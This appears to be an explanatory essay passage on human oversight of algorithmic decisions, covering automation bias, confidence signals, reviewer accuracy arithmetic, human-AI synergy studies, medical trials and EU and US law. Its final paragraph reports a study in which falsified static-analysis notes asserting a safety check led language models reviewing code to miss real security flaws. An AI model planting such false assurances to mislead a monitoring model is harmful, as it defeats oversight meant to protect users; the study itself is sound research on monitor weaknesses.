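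Reviewers scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in. According to the trial's abstract, the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

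The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, which fairly measures the overall effect when half of the advice is wrong. Real advice should be wrong much less often, and the benefit then depends on how the cues affected cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice. Here are two invented possibilities that produce the same average.

| | Effect where advice was wrong | Effect where advice was right | Average if half is wrong | Average if a tenth is wrong |
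|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cues only help** | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| **Cues also cause doubt** | +20.2 | −5 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

The trial also tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. The reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy is the same for every case, so it can only change how much a doctor trusts ChatGPT in general. The light gives the doctor new information about the case, in effect a second opinion from three models. If the lights were mostly accurate, doctors could have improved by avoiding the red recommendations, without thinking any harder about medicine. That would still be good for patients, but the doctors would be relying on the lights instead of ChatGPT.

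### What if the light is wrong?

A confidence signal can create the same kind of error as the system it monitors. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a doctor catches 4 of them without a signal. When a red light marks low-confidence recommendations, she examines those carefully enough to catch every error among them, but accepts everything else. She then catches 7 errors if 7 of the 10 wrong recommendations get a red light, but only 3 if 3 do, which is fewer than she caught without the signal. The 7 she misses in that case are omission errors, because she overlooked problems that the signal didn't flag.

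Red lights on good recommendations also cause problems. At best, the doctor wastes time confirming that the advice was right, and at worst she replaces it with a wrong diagnosis of her own.

Models can probably recognise planted errors more easily than natural ones. Somebody added a mistake to ChatGPT's recommendation, so a model reading it might well notice it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may repeat it when rating the answer. Claude and Gemini come from other companies, but they have learned from much of the same medical writing and could share a misconception. All three might then confidently agree on the wrong diagnosis.

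Confidence can still be a useful guide. Bansal and colleagues used sets of 50 reviews. In each set, the AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews with lower confidence scores and 1 of the 25 with higher scores, so someone who checked only the lower half would have examined 7 of the 8 errors. The researchers first had to correct the scores, which did not originally match how often the AI was right. A hospital would need similar figures from its own patients before relying on a coloured light.

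Users are unlikely to discover a bad signal on their own. The West Point cadets followed an adviser labelled "tested" almost twice as often, although it was no more accurate, and doctors treating an invented disease kept believing a worthless classification throughout 60 patients. Qazi's team planned to compare the effects of different colours. A direct test would show doctors green lights on some wrong recommendations and compare their decisions with those of doctors who saw no lights.

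### Accountability

Making people answer for their decisions gives them a reason to check the advice they receive. In a version of their flight simulation published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick held some participants accountable for particular aspects of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is stronger evidence than the link they had found between feeling accountable and showing less bias among professional pilots, who may have felt accountable because they were already careful.

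Paying people for correct answers can similarly reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. But a bonus had no clear effect in the earlier greenhouse gas experiment, where people often did not know what to look for.

Accountability can also encourage over-reliance if managers apply it to only one kind of error. In Allegheny County, hotline workers need a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label but not to follow it. If an official has to justify every disagreement with the computer, and nobody asks about the times she wrongly agreed, agreeing is safer for her career.

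### Practising with a system that fails

Experiencing a system's mistake is more vivid than being told that it makes them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than the others, but still not completely. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it is better evidence that training can change how people check advice than that it will prevent accidents.

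The maze experiments suggest that seeing a few failures is not enough to make people catch wrong advice. In the version with small and medium mazes, two of the AI's ten practice recommendations were wrong, and people received immediate feedback on their answers, yet many still accepted wrong advice afterwards. Practice may work better if it teaches people where a system fails and lets them rehearse a check that would catch the error. For example, a system might fail with patients whose referral letters already suggest a diagnosis.

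Medical schools have started to teach students about AI's abilities and limits. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on the subject and then worked with a chatbot. It notes that research on such teaching remains limited. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from clinical diagnosis that prompts at the moment of decision improve accuracy more than teaching doctors about their biases in advance. The two can be combined, since a prompt to check helps a doctor more when she has already practised what to check.

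The table lists the most informative experiment for each remedy.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explaining the model's answer** | Bansal and colleagues, three tasks | Better decisions when advice is right | Often worse decisions when advice is wrong |
| **Explanations that are quick to check** | Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Less over-reliance and higher accuracy on hard mazes | Many decisions have no quick check |
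| **Clickable sources** | Kim and colleagues, factual questions | Less reliance on wrong answers, more on right ones | Unopened sources may make wrong answers convincing |
| **Cognitive forcing** | Buçinca and colleagues, meals | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64% | No clear gain in overall accuracy |
| **User answers first** | One of the three forcing rules in the same experiment | No significant difference from the other two rules | Extra time, and possible attachment to a wrong first answer |
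| **Accuracy reminder and coloured light** | Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians | 7.6 points when half the advice was wrong | Errors without a red light may pass unnoticed |
| **Accountability for accuracy** | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, simulated flights | Less automation bias | Encourages agreement if people answer only for overrides |
| **Training with failures** | Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, simulated plant | More thorough checking | Only 24 participants, and checking remained incomplete |

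## Does a human reviewer improve the decision?

A reviewer who catches half of a machine's mistakes can still make the final decisions less accurate, because she will also overturn some of its right answers. Suppose a machine assesses 1,000 insurance claims and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks them all, rejects 50 of the 100 wrong answers, and corrects 40 of those. She also replaces 45 of the 900 right answers (5%) with wrong ones. That leaves 900 + 40 − 45 = 895 right answers, an accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 90% for the machine alone.

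The general formula is:

joint accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d × r

Here a is the machine's accuracy, f is the share of its right answers that the reviewer rejects, d is the share of its wrong answers that she rejects, and r is the share of those rejected wrong answers that she corrects. Her corrections offset her mistaken rejections when f = (1 − a) × d × r ÷ a, which is about 4.4% in this example. The table shows results for the same reviewer working with more and less accurate machines.

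| Machine alone | Machine and reviewer | Break-even rate of wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| **90%** | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| **95%** | 92.3% | 2.1% |
| **99%** | 94.5% | 0.4% |

The reviewer raises the worst machine's accuracy by four points and lowers the best machine's by more than four. An insurer that tested her with its old software would have to test her again after buying a better version. She might also behave differently with the new version, rejecting fewer answers because she trusts it more, or missing more of its errors because the remaining ones are less obvious.

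These figures count every mistake equally. With the 90% machine, she corrects 40 mistakes and causes 45, but she still does more good than harm if the mistakes she corrects are, on average, more than an eighth worse than those she causes. That could easily be true if she mostly corrects refusals of urgent treatment and causes delays to routine payments.

### Formulas and experts

Whether a reviewer helps depends partly on how her judgement compares with the machine's. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace such comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. He made his predictions by counting how many of 21 facts about each person were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly more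 accurate than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with those of experts. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of them. Grove later led a search that found 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. The statistical method was clearly better in 64, the experts in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy.

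In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, so lack of information doesn't explain their results. In the full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of the experts' experience. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews. Interviews add information, but some of it may be vivid without being useful.

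The formulas have an impressive record, but a particular formula may still fail in a new place. The Leeds program for abdominal pain, for example, did better than senior doctors in Leeds but worse than doctors in Scotland.

The studies also compared people with formulas, so they can't show how people decide after seeing a formula's prediction. Grove and Meehl dismissed the suggestion that professionals should use both methods. If a formula predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and the parole board thinks he won't, the board can follow only one prediction.

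Meehl did allow for exceptions. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. However, reviewers may see exceptions where there are none. The hotline workers in Allegheny County often sensibly overrode faulty scores, but most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it.

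### Do people reject algorithms or prefer them?

Even if formulas usually predict better, people may not want to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people become less willing to use a formula after watching it make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers and used details from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Before the main task, one group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

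People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver whose own shortcut leads into a traffic jam will probably trust her judgement again the next day, but she may stop using a navigation app after it makes the same mistake once.

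Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some people read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged the earlier participants' guesses. People moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and those researchers expected algorithm aversion.

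The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's control groups, where nobody had seen the model make forecasts, people chose the model more often than the human alternative. Aversion appeared after people had seen it make mistakes. Logg's participants preferred an algorithm to other people, but this preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, as it is for a reviewer. If she hears about the machine's mistakes, she may start to overrule it too often.

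Even the people who appreciated the algorithm probably used it too little. Moving halfway toward someone's advice makes sense when it comes from one equally well-informed person, but this estimate was the average of 415 guesses and was only a pound off, so most people would have done better to adopt it completely. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts for a living. These professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than the public did, which made them less accurate.

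Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. An organisation could therefore let reviewers adjust forecasts within narrow limits, which would restrict the damage from a bad adjustment. But those limits would also stop a reviewer who knew about the broken leg from changing the forecast enough.

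### Better than either alone

Researchers call it augmentation when a person and a machine together do better than the person would alone. Synergy is a higher standard, which requires the pair to do better than either would alone. Augmentation is enough for a company to claim that its advisory software helps doctors. But if a hospital could let the software decide by itself, it also needs to know whether doctors using the software do better than the software alone.

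Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23.

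| Type of experiment | Together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| **All** | −0.23 |
| **Choosing between fixed options** | −0.27 |
| **Creating something, such as text or an image** | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| **AI stronger alone** | −0.54 |
| **Person stronger alone** | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an earlier study that used the same kind of interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and people with the AI were 69% accurate. On photographs of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

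In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. When the AI is much better at the task than the person, most of the person's changes are likely to be mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong about it. If so, a reviewer is most useful on tasks that people already do well, where the organisation needs the AI least.

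The 46 physicians described earlier, who worked with a language model, allow a rough check of this idea. When a physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right, the physician's final answer was right about 64% of the time, regardless of which had been right at first. If the model had been right in 55 of 100 such disagreements and the physicians in 45, the physicians' final answers would be right in about 64, more than either alone. But if the model had been right in 80, always following it would produce about 16 more right answers than the physicians reached.

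By the same arithmetic, physicians who had been right in 80 cases would also become less accurate if they consulted the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when people alone outperformed the AI, so the people in those experiments must have done more than follow advice at a fixed rate. This supports the researchers' explanation, although they did not test it directly.

The comparison with "the better of the two" also sets the standard slightly too high. Researchers pick the winner after seeing the scores, so they will sometimes pick the one that was merely lucky. The effect is largest in small experiments where person and machine are nearly equal. It can't explain a loss as large as 0.54 when the AI is clearly stronger, but it could account for part of the overall −0.23.

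Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides an update on generative AI alone, using a system of AI agents that finds papers, reads them and extracts the results. The system had included 420 papers by 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had measured how well the AI did by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

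The older experiments can be read more hopefully, because they gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical participant had one session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no information about which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback on the right answers.

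When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than either did alone (by 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (by 0.31). The first estimate rests on 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Dietvorst's participants also had feedback, and they became less willing to use the better forecaster. But they had to choose one forecaster for all ten forecasts, whereas a reviewer can use feedback to learn which kinds of cases the machine gets wrong.

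Many real reviewers, such as bail judges, can't get such feedback on every case.

### Reviewing some cases instead of all

A reviewer can limit her checks to the decisions with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose the same reviewer sees only the insurance machine's 200 lowest-scoring claims, and these contain 70 of its 100 errors. She would correct 28 errors and spoil six or seven right answers. Joint accuracy would rise to about 92%, and she would do a fifth of the work. This works only if the confidence scores are a good guide to the machine's errors.

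*AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The strongest evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, AI software gave each examination a risk score, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. These radiologists could see the score and, for riskier examinations, the software's marks on the image.

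Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.0 with the standard method. They also did 44% fewer readings with the software and called back almost the same share of healthy women (1.5%, compared with 1.4%). Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often dangerous. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not lead radiologists to miss more of these cancers.

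MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. No group of women in the trial had their mammograms read by software alone, so the results don't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

Most trials of language models have had the same limitation, but Ethan Goh and colleagues also tested the model by itself. In 2024 they gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with ordinary reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the second group. A 2025 trial with 92 doctors tested decisions about treatment and further tests. Using GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. Doctors did not clearly improve on the model's own performance in either trial.

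In clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, software reviewed clinicians' notes during each visit and interrupted only when it found a serious problem, much like the critiquing systems of the 1980s. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared almost 40,000 visits by clinicians with and without this tool. Doctors who later judged the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI, which supplied the language model, also took part in the study.

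Other medical evidence is broadly similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' analysis of 52 studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. The paper also describes a randomised study in which people using AI to find patients suitable for cancer trials were as accurate as people reading the records by hand, and much faster. A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy may still be worthwhile if working with AI saves time.

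*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits from combining people and AI. But researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task. Unlike MASAI, few studies followed patients to see whether they became healthier.

### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions mostly assume that a human reviewer protects people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

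The word "solely" leaves a way round the rule. A bank could have a program score every loan application and pay a clerk to approve whatever the program suggests. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

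Under this ruling, the test is how much the advice influences the outcome, which is a better test than whether a person was present. But influence is hard to measure. A lender might refuse 95% of applicants with low scores because its staff follow the score, or because they read the same bank statements as the scoring system and reach the same conclusion. To find out which, someone would have to give staff some applications without scores.

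It is also unclear how much explanation the applicant can demand. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) note in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that experts disagree about whether the GDPR includes a right to explanation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with reviewers more directly. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

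Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. In Skitka's flight simulations, teaching students about it reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Article 14 requires more for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs, who worked together, did no better than individuals. Two people who can't see each other's answers may do better, unless the same photograph misleads them both.

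These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used for tasks such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in products such as medical devices. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from American medical device regulation, partly on the basis that a human can review its recommendations. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. A program that recommends a dose and links to the laboratory result and the guideline might be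 exempt, while one that analyses X-rays would not.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version generally excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is medically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This change may not remove much protection, since radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed wrong diagnoses more often when GPT-4 gave a ranked list than when it gave a single answer.

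The condition about independent review is sensible, because people are most likely to correct advice they can check. But it requires only that a doctor be able to check the advice, so a company can meet it with a link that hardly any doctor opens.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because governments can justify adopting faulty or unsuitable algorithms by promising that a person will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, officials can blame the reviewer instead of those who chose the system.

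Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine and reject the proposal. For the insurance machine, this would mean measuring how often reviewers reject its right and wrong answers before anyone relies on their review.

The evidence supports much of this. Reviewers regularly accept wrong advice, and when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, adding the reviewer has usually lowered accuracy. But "unable" is too strong as a general claim, because the Allegheny County hotline workers and the people in the bird experiment had information or skill that the machine lacked. An agency could ask whether its own reviewers have either.

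Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason for having a reviewer. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to ask an official why, show the official a document that wasn't entered into the program, and know who is responsible for the decision. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists accountability among the things people must contribute, because an AI system "cannot bear responsibility". A court can order an official to explain a decision and can hold an agency liable for it.

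This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for having a person approve every decision. People who appeal are more likely than others to have received a wrong decision, and they often bring new evidence, such as the payslips in the Robodebt cases. A reviewer of appeals therefore sees more errors and can recognise them more easily. But many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, perhaps because they are ill or assume the computer is right, so an agency would still need to check a sample of uncontested decisions.

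Reviewers also need the power to change the decisions they are responsible for. Abgrall and colleagues ask how a doctor can take responsibility for a decision based on a model she does not fully understand. An official with two minutes per case and no authority to change the result is in a worse position, because she has to sign off on errors she can't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

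### Can a language model do the reviewing?

A language model could review thousands of decisions without getting tired, but it can defer to a tool as people do. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked 11 versions of language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of computer code. Some received notes from a program that analyses code, some of which the researchers had falsified. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced their accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step and then showing the model which notes were false raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances. A second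 model gained about half as much, which could be due to chance. All the models could see the code, so they could have caught the false notes. As with the students who had reliable gauges in front of them, being assured that all was well seems to have left them little reason to look.
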